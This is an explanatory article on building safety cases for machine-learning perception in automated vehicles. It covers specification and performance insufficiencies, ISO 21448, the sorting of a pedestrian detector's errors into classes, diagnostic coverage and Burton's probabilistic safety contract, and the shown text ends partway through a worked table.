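# Arguing safety separately for each class of machine-learning insufficiency, and why one mitigation rarely suffices

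## What is an insufficiency, and what must a safety case show about it?

A machine-learning insufficiency is a weakness in a trained model, or in its specification, that can lead to wrong outputs even when no component has broken and the code has no mistakes. The term comes from road-vehicle safety. Before using such a model where its errors could injure someone, a manufacturer must argue in a document called a safety case that dangerous errors will be rare enough. Some safety engineers argue separately for each kind of weakness, because a model can fail in largely unrelated ways and a safeguard against one kind of error may not prevent another.

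Most of the work on this method concerns automated driving, and a common example is the pedestrian detector. A camera behind the windscreen takes, say, twenty pictures a second. A neural network, a program whose numerical settings are learned from labelled images, draws a box around each person in the picture, and the car brakes when a box lies in its path. The network can miss a person (a false negative) or report one who is not there (a false positive), so other software usually checks the boxes before the car brakes. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore separates the ML model, which is the trained network alone, from the ML system, which is the network plus the processing that checks or corrects its outputs. The safety requirement applies to the system, so a mediocre model with a good check may be acceptable even when a better model without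 one is not.

### The safety case and how engineers draw one

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, to a British defence standard. Under this definition, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a detector on lit city streets therefore does not cover country lanes at night, even if the software is identical.

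Every safety case contains claims, which are statements that can be true or false ("the system detects every pedestrian within 40 metres in time to stop"). Evidence, such as test reports, reviews of the training data and analyses of past errors, supports the claims. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it usually deserves the most time from a sceptical reader. A safety case also contains assumptions, which are statements accepted without evidence. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a guide from a maker of diagramming software, describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

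Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose reference text is ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The main claim, or goal, sits in a rectangle at the top. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, which explains how the argument splits the goal into smaller ones. The branches end in circles that point to items of evidence, and context and assumptions are attached at the sides. fortiss, a German research institute, also lists a "defeater", a node that a reviewer can use to challenge any other node.

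*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) contains a tree of this kind for a function built with supervised learning, and it transfers easily to the pedestrian detector. The top goal is that the detector meets its safety requirements. Context boxes give those requirements in numbers, such as how closely the system must locate a hazardous object (within 20 centimetres) and how often it may fall outside that tolerance. Two assumptions describe the traffic environment and the quality of the camera signal. A third is that a separate argument covers software bugs and hardware faults. The strategy is to show that the developers have found the insufficiencies and their causes, and have either reduced them or made them harmless. One branch below the strategy concerns the written requirements, and another concerns the data. The data branch splits into a claim that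 the images represent the streets where the car will drive and a claim that their labels are accurate.

An argument can be neatly laid out as a tree and still be unsound. The same paper reports that specialists still disagreed in 2023 about whether anyone could make a convincing safety case for something as complex as camera-based obstacle detection.

### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, predates carmakers' use of neural networks. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a failed memory chip or a line of code that divides by zero. Engineers who follow it assume that the intended function is safe and guard against departures from it.

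A pedestrian detector can injure someone even when its camera and processor work correctly and its code has no bugs, because the network can still fail to detect a person in plain view. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses such cases in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022. The standard covers hazards that arise "despite these systems being free from the faults" that ISO 26262 addresses, and ISO names functions that use machine learning as a particular concern. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes functional safety as "inward looking", towards the components, whereas SOTIF requires engineers to look outwards as well, at what the sensors and the decision-making can cope with.

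Koopman and Widen recount a crash that fits the second description. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus. Its tracking software had detected both halves of the bus but kept only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the rear half.

ISO says that insufficiencies need different measures from the design faults covered by the older standard, though it concedes that insufficiencies could also be read as systematic faults. The distinction seems right in practice, since a code review that finds a division by zero will not reveal that a badly trained network performs poorly on people in dark raincoats. The newer standard does not cover cybersecurity threats, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since October 2025.

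Under ISO 21448, an insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates both with an object detector. If the developers specified a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive, the specification is insufficient, and even a detector that meets it will report obstacles too late. If the range is adequate but the detector misses too many obstacles within it, the performance is insufficient. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a mundane example of a specification gap, in which a driving function could not handle uncommon freeway signs because the specification omitted them.

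A pedestrian detector is hard to specify. Burton gives "Detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement too superficial to use. Somebody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden behind a parked car the system must still detect one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 offers general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding specification insufficiencies.

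Machine learning also makes the two harder to tell apart. Developers supply labelled images instead of a written description of a pedestrian. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) accordingly treats the data as the specification of a learned component, one that "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect an image of every possible scene. If the images include hardly any wheelchair users, one engineer may call this a gap in the implicit specification and another a failure of the network to generalise. Both views are defensible, and either way a safety case probably needs evidence about both the data and the network's behaviour.

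Circular definitions are a further problem for anyone who wants to quantify insufficiencies. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448 defines insufficiencies and triggering conditions by their contribution to "hazardous behaviour". Neither standard defines that term, and the diagrams in ISO 21448 explain it by insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Putze and colleagues proposed starting from harm and defining the other terms step by step from there.

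### From too few images to a car that does not brake

Burton describes how an insufficiency leads to an unsafe action as a chain of causes. Wheelchair users make a convenient, though invented, case.

The training set has very few images of people in wheelchairs. This causes the insufficiency, which is that the network generalises poorly to seated people, whose outline is lower and wider than a walking person's. The insufficiency has no effect for months because the car encounters nobody in a wheelchair. Then, on a wet evening, a man in a wheelchair comes out from between two parked vans. This scene is the triggering condition, an input or situation that exposes the insufficiency. It includes the rain and bad light as well as the man, since the network might have detected him on a bright morning. The network draws no box around him, which is the model error.

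At this point the system can still recover. Suppose its designers have added a check that compares the camera's boxes with radar and raises an alarm when a solid object has no box. On this evening the radar echo from the wheelchair merges with the echo from the van, and the software discards it, so the check fails. The car holds its speed, which is the hazardous action. Whether the man is harmed depends on other circumstances, such as whether he notices the car and can stop.

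Czarnecki and Kuwajima stress that a momentary false negative, such as a pedestrian missed in one picture, may delay braking only briefly, and the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the false negative persists, the lost braking may become impossible to make up. At 50 kilometres an hour and twenty pictures a second, the car travels about 70 centimetres between pictures, so it travels about 28 metres during forty consecutive misses. The error rate per picture, which most image benchmarks report, can therefore be a poor guide to danger, because the same number of misses may be harmless when scattered but fatal when consecutive.

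Engineers can interrupt the chain near its start or near its end. A design-time measure acts before release and makes the insufficiency rarer, for instance by adding images of wheelchair users. A run-time measure, such as the radar comparison, works on the road and keeps the vehicle from acting on an error. The case for using both is that design-time measures never remove every insufficiency. Besides gaps in the data, the National Academies list mistakes in the human labels, learned models' tendency to do worse on rare cases, and spurious correlations, as with a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. They conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers have to plan for this.

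The chain adapts a much older model, which Burton credits. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, grew out of committee work begun in 1980 and distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors never affect the service delivered. The wheelchair case fits this model fairly well. The insufficiency is a dormant fault, the wet evening activates it, the missing box is the error, and the absent braking is the failure. The 2004 paper also allows for a service that fails because its specification was inadequate, so the idea of a specification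 insufficiency is hardly new.

Their phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" implies that identifying a cause takes judgement. One can always ask why the images were missing, and then why the company collected its images where it did. In an earlier paper, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell remark that the concept of a fault serves to stop this recursion. Analysts must decide where to stop, and two competent analysts may well trace the same missed pedestrian to different causes.

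### The safety contract

What, then, does the case have to show? Burton, following earlier work with colleagues, states it as a contract between the ML system and the rest of the car:

for all i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, i is one of them, and M(i) is the ML system's output for i. A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantees. The formula means that whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantees. For the pedestrian detector, A might require a paved city street, a speed below 50 kilometres an hour and a clean lens. G might require that the system correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any run of N consecutive pictures, with the box close enough to the person's true position to avoid a collision. Because this guarantee covers runs of pictures, the natural input is a short sequence rather than a single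 frame.

The contract doesn't cover inputs outside A, so someone or something has to keep the car within A. A system's operational design domain consists of the places, weather, traffic and speeds it was designed for. Koopman and Widen note that conventional safety engineering often relied on a human operator to enforce these limits, such as a pilot who stays out of extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce them itself. It may well use cameras and learned models to do so, but the National Academies observe that a machine-learning detector of fog or darkness will make errors too.

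Nobody can prove the contract for every input. There are more than 10^7,000,000 possible colour pictures with one million pixels, so testing them all is impossible. A mathematical proof would need a formal definition of "this picture contains a pedestrian" to check the network against, and none exists. According to the National Academies, formal methods can certify that certain small changes to a picture leave the output unchanged, but these methods do not scale to large networks. The contract in its strict form is also almost certainly false for a real detector, which will eventually miss someone.

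So the requirement becomes a probability:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

The left side is the probability that the output meets the guarantees, given that the input meets the assumptions, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability that counts as safe enough. Under ISO 21448, developers set such criteria for their own system. As an example of a strict criterion, Putze and colleagues cite civil aviation, where catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion hours.

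The weighting is difficult because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of scene occurs on the road. Developers instead measure a failure rate, λ, on a sample. λ is the number of sampled inputs that meet A and violate G, divided by the number that meet A. Developers then check whether 1 − λ exceeds AC. As Burton acknowledges, this treats all the sampled inputs as equally likely, and the result holds only as far as the sample resembles what occurs on the road.

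Suppose the detector misses one wheelchair user in five. If wheelchair users account for one in 10,000 of the pedestrians in the test set, they add 2 misses per 100,000 pedestrians to the measured rate, which is easy to overlook. On a route past a hospital, where they might be one in 1,000, the same network would add 20. The overall rate can therefore meet the acceptance criterion while one kind of error exceeds it on a particular street. This is a large part of the reason for arguing each kind separately. Burton proposes setting a validation target, a measurable threshold, for each relevant property of the model, and inferring from several kinds of evidence together that the system meets its acceptance criterion. He acknowledges that a "leap of faith" remains in that inference, and says the aim is to keep it small.

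### Coverage

The safety case must also state the coverage of each run-time check, which is the share of hazardous errors it catches in time. An alarm counts as in time only if the car can still stop. If a detector makes 40 hazardous errors per million encounters with pedestrians and the radar comparison catches 36 of them in time, the comparison's coverage is 90 per cent. The residual failure rate, which is the rate of hazardous errors left after all measures have acted, is then 4 per million.

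The idea of coverage comes from hardware. The first electronic computers had such unreliable parts that their builders duplicated or triplicated them and compared the results. A spare part helps only if the machine detects that the original has failed. Avižienis and colleagues credit Bouricius, Carter and Schneider with introducing coverage to the mathematics of reliability, where it means the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred.

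Hardware engineers rate a safeguard separately against each failure mode of a component, because its coverage can differ between them. For example, a parity bit is an extra bit that records whether the number of ones in a stretch of memory is odd or even. It catches 100 per cent of errors in which one bit flips, but none in which two flip at once, because two flips don't change whether the count is odd or even. Its average coverage would therefore depend on how often each kind of error occurs in a particular chip.

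Burton applies this to machine learning and keeps the hardware engineers' term, diagnostic coverage, for the proportion of errors of one class that the run-time measures detect. Developers compare this figure with the proportion required for that class. He notes that filters may catch a large share of false positives, but that for some classes, such as false negatives, there may be no effective run-time measure, in which case developers must rely on the design and training of the model. The analogy with hardware is weak in one respect. Engineers know how memory chips fail from physics and from decades of returned parts, whereas the developers of a newly trained network have to compile their own list of failure modes, as Burton does in a table of error classes for a pedestrian detector.

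## How are a model's failures sorted into classes?

An error class is a group of errors that share the same kind of wrong output and the same underlying insufficiency, so a safety case can cover the whole group with one argument. Burton's table gives each class a row, with columns for the wrong output, the insufficiency behind it, the cause of that insufficiency, a design-time measure, a run-time measure and a metric. Missed pedestrians appear in several rows because several unrelated insufficiencies can cause them.

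The version below keeps those columns for the detector behind the windscreen. Its entries are illustrative and not Burton's own, though he or other engineers have proposed most of the measures.

| Wrong output | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Run-time measure | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian (wheelchair user) | Poor generalisation to a rare outline | Too few such people in the training images | Add images of wheelchair users | Comparison with radar | Miss rate on a test set of wheelchair users |
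| Missed pedestrian (heavy rain) | Poor robustness to noise | Training images too clean | Add artificial noise to the images | Lower speed in heavy rain | Rise in the miss rate as noise increases |
| Missed pedestrian (half hidden) | Reliance on one part of the body | Too few half-hidden people in the images | Train on partly covered figures | Lower speed beside parked vehicles | Miss rate by share of the body visible |
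| Missed pedestrian (box comes and goes) | Instability from one picture to the next | Training on single pictures | Train for equal outputs on near-identical pictures | Tracker that carries a box across short gaps | Longest run of consecutive misses |
| False alarm | Confusion of background shapes with people | Spurious correlations in the images | Add images of the confusing backgrounds | Plausibility check on size and movement | False alarms per picture |
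| Box in the wrong place | Imprecise localisation | Carelessly drawn boxes in the labels | Correct the labels | Distance check against radar | Share of boxes outside the tolerance |

The extra pictures in the wheelchair row will do little to help the model detect a standing adult in heavy rain. For that case, the developers can add artificial noise to the training images. The car can also slow down in bad weather, which Burton counts as a measure external to the ML system.

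The half-hidden pedestrian needs a different approach. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes how developers might discover this weakness with a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. If only a pedestrian's legs are coloured, the network will probably miss a person whose legs are behind a car.

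When a box comes and goes, the network recognises the person in most pictures, but some slight change makes it lose them in the others. A tracker, software that follows an object from picture to picture, can keep the box in place across a gap of two or three pictures. It can't help with the wheelchair user, because the network never drew a box for the tracker to follow.

A filter can discard a false alarm that implies a pedestrian four metres tall, but when the network misses a pedestrian, there is no box for the filter to check. A misplaced box may come from the labels. If the annotators drew their boxes carelessly, the network learns to misplace boxes in the same way, and a test against equally careless labels won't reveal the error.

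### Sorting by output, by source or by hazard

Sorting failures by wrong output alone would be simpler. Sämann and colleagues list false positives, false negatives, unreliable confidence scores, answers that come too late, and bounding boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place. Software can do most of this sorting by comparing the network's output with the labels. The car's designers can also use the list to anticipate consequences, since a missed person may lead to a collision and a false alarm to needless braking.

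In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch argue that tackling wrong outputs directly is not enough. Very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output, depending on the underlying weakness, and may need different remedies. They give two examples of a network that fails to recognise a stop sign. In the first, the scene contains a patch designed to fool the network. The weakness is brittleness, meaning that small changes to a picture can cause large changes in the output, and possible remedies are training on manipulated pictures and combining the camera with another sensor. In the second, the network has never seen a sign of that design, and they suggest monitoring for unfamiliar inputs during operation. An engineer who logged both cases as "missed stop sign" and installed only the monitor might leave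 the car vulnerable to such patches.

The argument is convincing for design-time measures, which have to act on the weakness itself, but less so for some run-time checks. A digital map that records every stop sign would reveal both misses, whatever caused them, though somebody would still have to test the map against both.

Abrecht and colleagues sort a model's failures by source. They define a "safety concern" as a source of an insufficiency in the network, and they list fourteen in four groups.

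| Where the concern originates | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Limits on how fully anyone can specify the operational design domain; data that cover it insufficiently; changes in the world over time |
| Data preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases in the data; mismatch between the development data and the data met in operation |
| The network itself | Side effects of choices made in building the model; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
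| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment between what developers intended, specified and built; performance measures that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

The groups roughly match the teams in a company that can address them, which was part of the aim. The list can also be reused from one project to the next, whereas a remedy usually has to fit a particular system. The 2020 version had nine concerns. After discussions with engineers, the Bosch team split one of them (data that poorly approximate the real world) into four and added two more. The boundaries are evidently drawn partly for convenience.

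Several of the fourteen are also not classes of error. Leakage, where near-copies of the training pictures turn up in the test set, makes the measured error rate unreliable, but nobody can attribute a particular missed pedestrian to it. The same is true of incomprehensibility. A safety engineer can use the list to look for possible sources of error, but cannot assign an error rate to every entry.

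Sämann and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they sort insufficiencies by the property the network lacks: generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility or efficiency. They claim that these five cover the insufficiencies of neural networks comprehensively. Perhaps they do, but a lack of explainability makes errors harder to investigate; it doesn't by itself make the network miss anyone.

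Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the hazard. They ask whether the component's output was accurate, and whether the component performed as validation gave its developers reason to expect. The answers give four "hazard contribution modes", and in two of them an accurate output still contributes to a hazard. In the expected and accurate mode, a lane-keeping system may locate a lane marking correctly and still steer the car into the next lane, because roadworkers had removed that marking but left traces of it. Their example of an unexpected and accurate output is an unmanned aircraft that has learned from rewards to avoid collisions by banking left. This is often a good choice, but in a sudden head-on encounter the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right.

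The remaining modes involve errors. An expected error can occur when small sensor inaccuracies together make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is. An unexpected error might occur when the network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, although its average test results were good.

A count of wrong outputs would miss the removed lane marking, because the output agrees with the label. Any division by output has this gap, which seems a good reason to go through the modes at least once for each component. The modes also help in choosing a remedy. Smith and colleagues think that better data and training can largely prevent the expected modes, while handling the unexpected ones depends more on detection and recovery during operation. But the modes are too broad to serve as error classes. A pedestrian detector's missed wheelchairs and misplaced bounding boxes could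 both count as expected errors, though they have nothing else in common. Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim that they are complete.

Burton's pairing of output and insufficiency looks like the most practical of these divisions for a safety case that has to include numbers. The output determines what the car may do wrong, while the developers' options for addressing it depend on the insufficiency.

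### Working forwards and backwards

Engineers can fill in such a table from either side. Inductive analysis works forwards from a weakness to its consequences. The classic form is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would cause. For the detector, they might find only forty wheelchair users in the training images, predict that the detector would miss wheelchair users, and then ask whether the radar comparison would catch those misses and whether the car could still stop.

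Smith and colleagues describe their method as a bottom-up analysis of this sort, to use alongside FMEA. They say it differs from FMEA because some failure modes never contribute to a hazard, and some hazardous outputs, such as the accurately located old lane marking, are not failures of the component.

Deductive analysis works backwards from an observed failure to its cause. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) contains an early example. The researchers took a detector called Checkerboards, which performed best on most subsets of the test set, and adjusted it to give one false positive per ten pictures. They collected 402 false positives and 148 misses at that setting and sorted each error by hand into exactly one visually distinctive group. They concluded that the false positives had well-defined sources that developers could target.

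An inductive analysis can find a weakness before it has hurt anyone, but only if an engineer thinks of it. A deductive analysis doesn't depend on that, but it can find only weaknesses that have already caused an error in the sample. A sample of 148 misses has about a one in seven chance of including a kind that accounts for one in a thousand of all misses.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* allows either direction or both, and makes the analysis part of a loop. The developers train the network, evaluate it, analyse the causes and effects of its insufficiencies, and use the result to revise the data, the design and the tests before retraining. The table of error classes therefore changes during development. A row may split when its errors turn out to have two causes, and retraining may add a row by introducing a new weakness.

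### What makes a division usable

The purpose of the classes is to support a calculation. Suppose that the detector makes hazardous errors of class k at a rate λₖ, and that the run-time measures have coverage cₖ for that class. The residual failure rate is then

λ_residual = λ₁(1 − c₁) + λ₂(1 − c₂) + … + λₙ(1 − cₙ)

The sum is correct only if each error belongs to exactly one class. (Whether every error belongs to some class is a separate difficulty.) Engineers must also be able to measure the rates, so two people who look at the same labelled picture should assign it to the same class. The members of a class should also respond similarly to the same safeguard. Otherwise, cₖ will change with the mix of cases, as the parity bit's average coverage changes with the mix of errors.

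*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows how far explicit rules can go towards meeting the first two requirements. It uses CityPersons, a set of street pictures with a labelled box around each pedestrian, and labels that assign every pixel to a person, a car, a tree and so on. A program uses the pixel labels to decide whether someone is largely hidden, and by what. People hidden by objects form one class, people hidden by other people form another, and people hidden by both go into an "ambiguous" class, so nobody counts under two causes. People in clear view go into the foreground or background class. The rules sort every labelled person, whether or not a detector finds them, so each class has a known total from which its miss rate can be calculated.

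A braking calculation sets the line between foreground and background. For a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour on a slippery road, with 0.4 seconds of processing time, Feifel and colleagues calculate a distance of 22 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels high in these pictures at that distance, so anyone in clear view who appears at least 190 pixels high counts as foreground. The same formula gives 45 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, so the class would have to change with the speeds in the operational design domain.

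Feifel and colleagues classify false alarms by applying rules in a fixed order. If the centre of a box is close to that of a real person, the error is one of scale. If the centres are not close but the box overlaps a person by a certain amount, the error is one of localisation. Any other false alarm is a "ghost", which they consider the most disruptive kind for an automated car because it is unconnected to any pedestrian. A box that satisfies two rules counts only under the earlier one. Engineers could use ordered rules for almost any list of classes, but the order affects the size of each class, so they ought to justify it.

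The rules sort by size and visibility, which doesn't guarantee that the members of a class respond alike to a mitigation. For example, the foreground class can contain a walking adult and a wheelchair user, whom the network may miss for different reasons.

A class can be too coarse to show how detectors differ. Feifel and colleagues compile published results for ten pedestrian detectors. The usual benchmark covers a "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, in which at least 65 per cent of each person is visible. On this subset, two of the detectors, BGCNet and F2DNet, have nearly the same average miss rate, at 8.8 and 8.7 per cent. For people who are less than 65 per cent visible, the rates are 43.9 and 32.6 per cent. A developer who compared only the benchmark figures would miss this difference. The subset can also leave out people who matter a great deal, such as a pedestrian directly in front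 of the car with others crowded around.

A coarse class can also hide a gap in the run-time protection. In an invented example, a detector makes 100 hazardous misses of partly hidden people per million encounters, and the safety case treats them as a single class with a required coverage of 85 per cent. The radar comparison catches 88 of the 90 misses that involve people behind hedges or signposts. It catches only one of the other ten, which involve children behind parked vans, because the children's radar echoes merge with the echo from the van. The class passes with 89 per cent coverage overall, even though coverage for the children is 10 per cent.

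On a residential street where the two kinds of miss are equally common, overall coverage would fall to about 54 per cent, even with the same network and radar. If the developers had put each kind of miss in its own class, they would have found the problem before release. They might then have lowered the speed limit beside parked vans, which they had no reason to consider while the single combined class was passing.

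**Overlapping classes.** Suppose a safety case has one class for misses in rain and another for misses at night. Test drives produce 50 hazardous misses: 10 in rain by day, 20 on dry nights and 20 on rainy nights. The rain class contains 30 misses and the night class 40, which add up to 70 because the 20 on rainy nights are counted twice. This overstates the failure rate, which may seem harmless because it errs on the side of caution.

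The same double counting is dangerous when developers assess safeguards. If one check catches 24 of the 30 misses in rain and another catches 30 of the 40 at night, together they appear to have caught 54 out of 50. The true number is between 34 and 50, depending on how many rainy-night misses both checks caught, so up to 16 misses could remain. A third class for rainy nights, like the ambiguous class of Feifel and colleagues, removes the double counting and lets developers count the remaining misses in each class.

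Abrecht and colleagues say that overlap between their safety concerns is not a problem, because a remedy for the shared part serves both concerns. This is true when the concerns are used only as a list of things to worry about. If changes in the world and mismatched data both call for a monitor that detects drift in the inputs, listing the monitor twice does no harm. But if someone assigns a failure rate to each concern and adds the rates, failures that fall under two concerns are counted twice.

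Classes can be too narrow to be useful. Each class needs its own test cases, and a class for children in wheelchairs behind vans on rainy nights would probably have none. A reasonable rule is to split a class only when there is evidence that a safeguard works on one part of it and fails on another.

### When the cause is only a hypothesis

Engineers often can't tell why the network made an error, which makes it hard to sort failures by cause. Nobody wrote the rule by which the network missed the man in the wheelchair, and its millions of numerical settings do not reveal one. The University of York's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations*, part of its guidance on assurance, notes that this lack of explainability often makes potential deviations from required behaviour harder to identify in machine learning than in more traditional systems. Slides for a talk on *Addressing uncertainty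 in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describe the causes of failure as only partly observable, because the causal factors are entangled. If so, the "cause" column of the table contains guesses, and a safety case built on it may credit a remedy with fixing something that didn't cause the failure.

The objection is serious, and plausible guesses do turn out wrong. The researchers who sorted the errors of the Checkerboards detector measured the contrast of each detection and found no apparent correlation between low contrast and a low detection score, even though one would expect a detector to struggle with pedestrians who hardly stand out from their background. A team that had spent its budget on low-contrast training images would probably have gained less than it expected.

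*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives the best reply, which is to back the safety analysis with targeted experiments. Developers can then treat a suspected cause as a hypothesis and test its predictions by changing one factor at a time. For the wheelchair case, they could stage or generate four sets of pictures that differ only in posture and weather. The network might miss 1 per cent of standing people and 3 per cent of seated people in dry weather, and 3 per cent of standing people and 20 per cent of seated people in rain. If the effects of posture and rain simply added up, the last figure would be about 5 per cent. Most of the misses in that set would therefore come from the combination, which should have its own class because neither "wheelchair" nor "rain" adequately names the cause.

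The second part of the reply follows from how Feifel and colleagues define their classes. If membership in a class depends on what is visible in the picture, the measured miss rate for that class is still valid even when the supposed cause is wrong. Suppose the developers blame a shortage of wheelchair images, add 5,000 of them and retrain. If the miss rate on new pictures of wheelchair users doesn't change, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete, but the safety case still contains the correct rate. A mistaken diagnosis wastes time and money, but it becomes dangerous mainly when the developers claim the remedy worked without measuring the miss rate again.

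This answers only part of the objection. A class defined by what is visible may still mix errors with different causes, and a run-time check may catch only some of them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* discusses as an example out-of-distribution detection, a run-time check that flags inputs unlike the training data. To measure how well it works, developers have to separate failures caused by unfamiliar inputs from those with other causes, but they lack a precise definition of "unfamiliar". The paper recommends dedicated tests, including some with synthetic images, which let developers vary one factor while keeping everything else fixed. That is hard to do on a real street. But Abrecht and colleagues name synthetic data as a possible source of mismatch with the real world, so developers who have confirmed a cause only on synthetic images still need to check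 it on photographs.

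## What has to be argued for each class?

After listing the error classes, developers have to show how often each class of error occurs and how much of it the rest of the system can tolerate. Burton sorts the evidence for this into four kinds.

The most direct kind of evidence is the measured failure rate of the whole ML system. The developers run the detector and its checks on a set of test scenes and count the failures, without looking inside the network. In practice, failures cluster on particular inputs, such as seated people in the rain, so a large sample isn't enough by itself. The lower the permitted failure rate, the more precise the estimate has to be. Burton therefore wants test scenes that represent the operational design domain and are also likely to expose failures. One set can hardly do both, because a set in which a third of the people use wheelchairs would expose failures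 to detect them but wouldn't resemble any real street. The developers need a second set or have to reweight the results.

Developers can also evaluate particular insufficiencies by measuring properties of the model on its own. Burton's examples include whether errors are scattered or consecutive, whether they are misses or false alarms, how the model performs on each relevant kind of input, and how much a picture can change before the output becomes wrong. Another is whether the network's confidence scores match its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of all boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a pedestrian. He also allows evidence from inside the network, such as heat maps, but notes that it may not measure errors directly and mainly supports the other tests.

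Evidence about run-time measures shows what proportion of the remaining hazardous errors they stop. Some measures extend the model, for example by adding an estimate of its uncertainty. Others check its outputs for implausible results, or repeat the calculation with a different algorithm or sensor. Measures outside the ML system also count, even though they don't catch the detector's errors. For example, a slower car has more time to stop, so the developers can relax the requirement on the detector.

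The remaining kind is design-time measures, which include a narrower operational design domain, a different type of network, stricter criteria for the training data and further tuning. Burton uses them when the other evidence isn't convincing enough, and judges their effect by repeating the measurements.

### From test results to a conclusion

Burton first writes down what it means to pass a single test:

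S ⊆ I ∧ ∀j ∈ S. A(j) ⇒ E(S, M) ≥ VT

S is the test set, a sample from the set I of all possible inputs, and j is any input in S. As in the safety contract, A(j) means that the input meets the assumptions. The evidence function E takes the test set and the system M and returns a number, which has to reach the validation target VT. Because of the "≥" sign, a higher number must be better, so developers would use a detection rate and not a miss rate.

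Read strictly, the formula holds whenever the assumptions on its left side are not met, so a test set made up entirely of country lanes at night would "pass" however badly the detector did. Burton clearly intends the test inputs to meet the assumptions, but it is safer to make that a separate condition on every test set.

With that condition understood, his equation 6 joins several tests:

[E₁(S₁, Mₘ) ≥ VT₁] ∧ … ∧ [Eₙ(Sₙ, Mₘ) ≥ VTₙ] ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

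The model's properties are numbered from 1 to n, and k stands for any of them. Property k has its own test set Sₖ, evidence function Eₖ and validation target VTₖ. Mₘ is the trained model alone. On the right, λ is the failure rate of the whole system and AC is the acceptance criterion. The equation therefore goes from measurements of the model to a conclusion about the system.

For many applications, Burton expects that no model will be good enough by itself. Equation 7 adds a second condition for each class:

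[E₁(S₁, Mₘ) ≥ VT₁ ∧ OT₁(S₁, Mₘ) ≥ DC₁] ∧ … ∧ [Eₙ(Sₙ, Mₘ) ≥ VTₙ ∧ OTₙ(Sₙ, Mₘ) ≥ DCₙ] ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

OTₖ is the measured diagnostic coverage for class k, and DCₖ is the required coverage. Design-time measures have no separate symbol because their effect should already appear in Eₖ.

Eₖ depends on every case in the test set, whereas OTₖ depends only on the cases the model got wrong. If the model misses 4 per cent of 4,000 wheelchair users, the developers have only 160 misses on which to judge the radar comparison. Improving the model leaves them with even fewer. They could create more misses by deleting correct boxes, but the radar might do better in those scenes than in scenes where the camera really fails.

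The "ind" beside the arrow stands for "inductive", which means that the left side of Burton's equations gives good reason to believe the right side but doesn't prove it. Suppose the developers photographed all their wheelchair users in summer. The detector meets every target, then in January misses people whose blankets hide the wheels. The test results are still correct, but the system may no longer meet its acceptance criterion. The conclusion could also be false because the model has a kind of error that nobody listed, or because the measured property has little to do with dangerous failures. Burton asks developers to argue explicitly that the property is relevant, by showing a clear correlation between the property, the accuracy of the method that measures it and the failures that remain.

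### Two classes argued in full

Burton's table includes both misses caused by poor generalisation and false alarms caused by spurious correlations, and the two need quite different arguments. The figures below are invented.

| Part of equation 7 | Missed wheelchair users | False alarms at crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Test set Sₖ | 4,000 encounters with wheelchair users | 50,000 approaches to crossings with nobody in the car's path |
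| Evidence function Eₖ | Share of people detected in time | Share of approaches without a false alarm |
| Validation target VTₖ | 95% | 97% |
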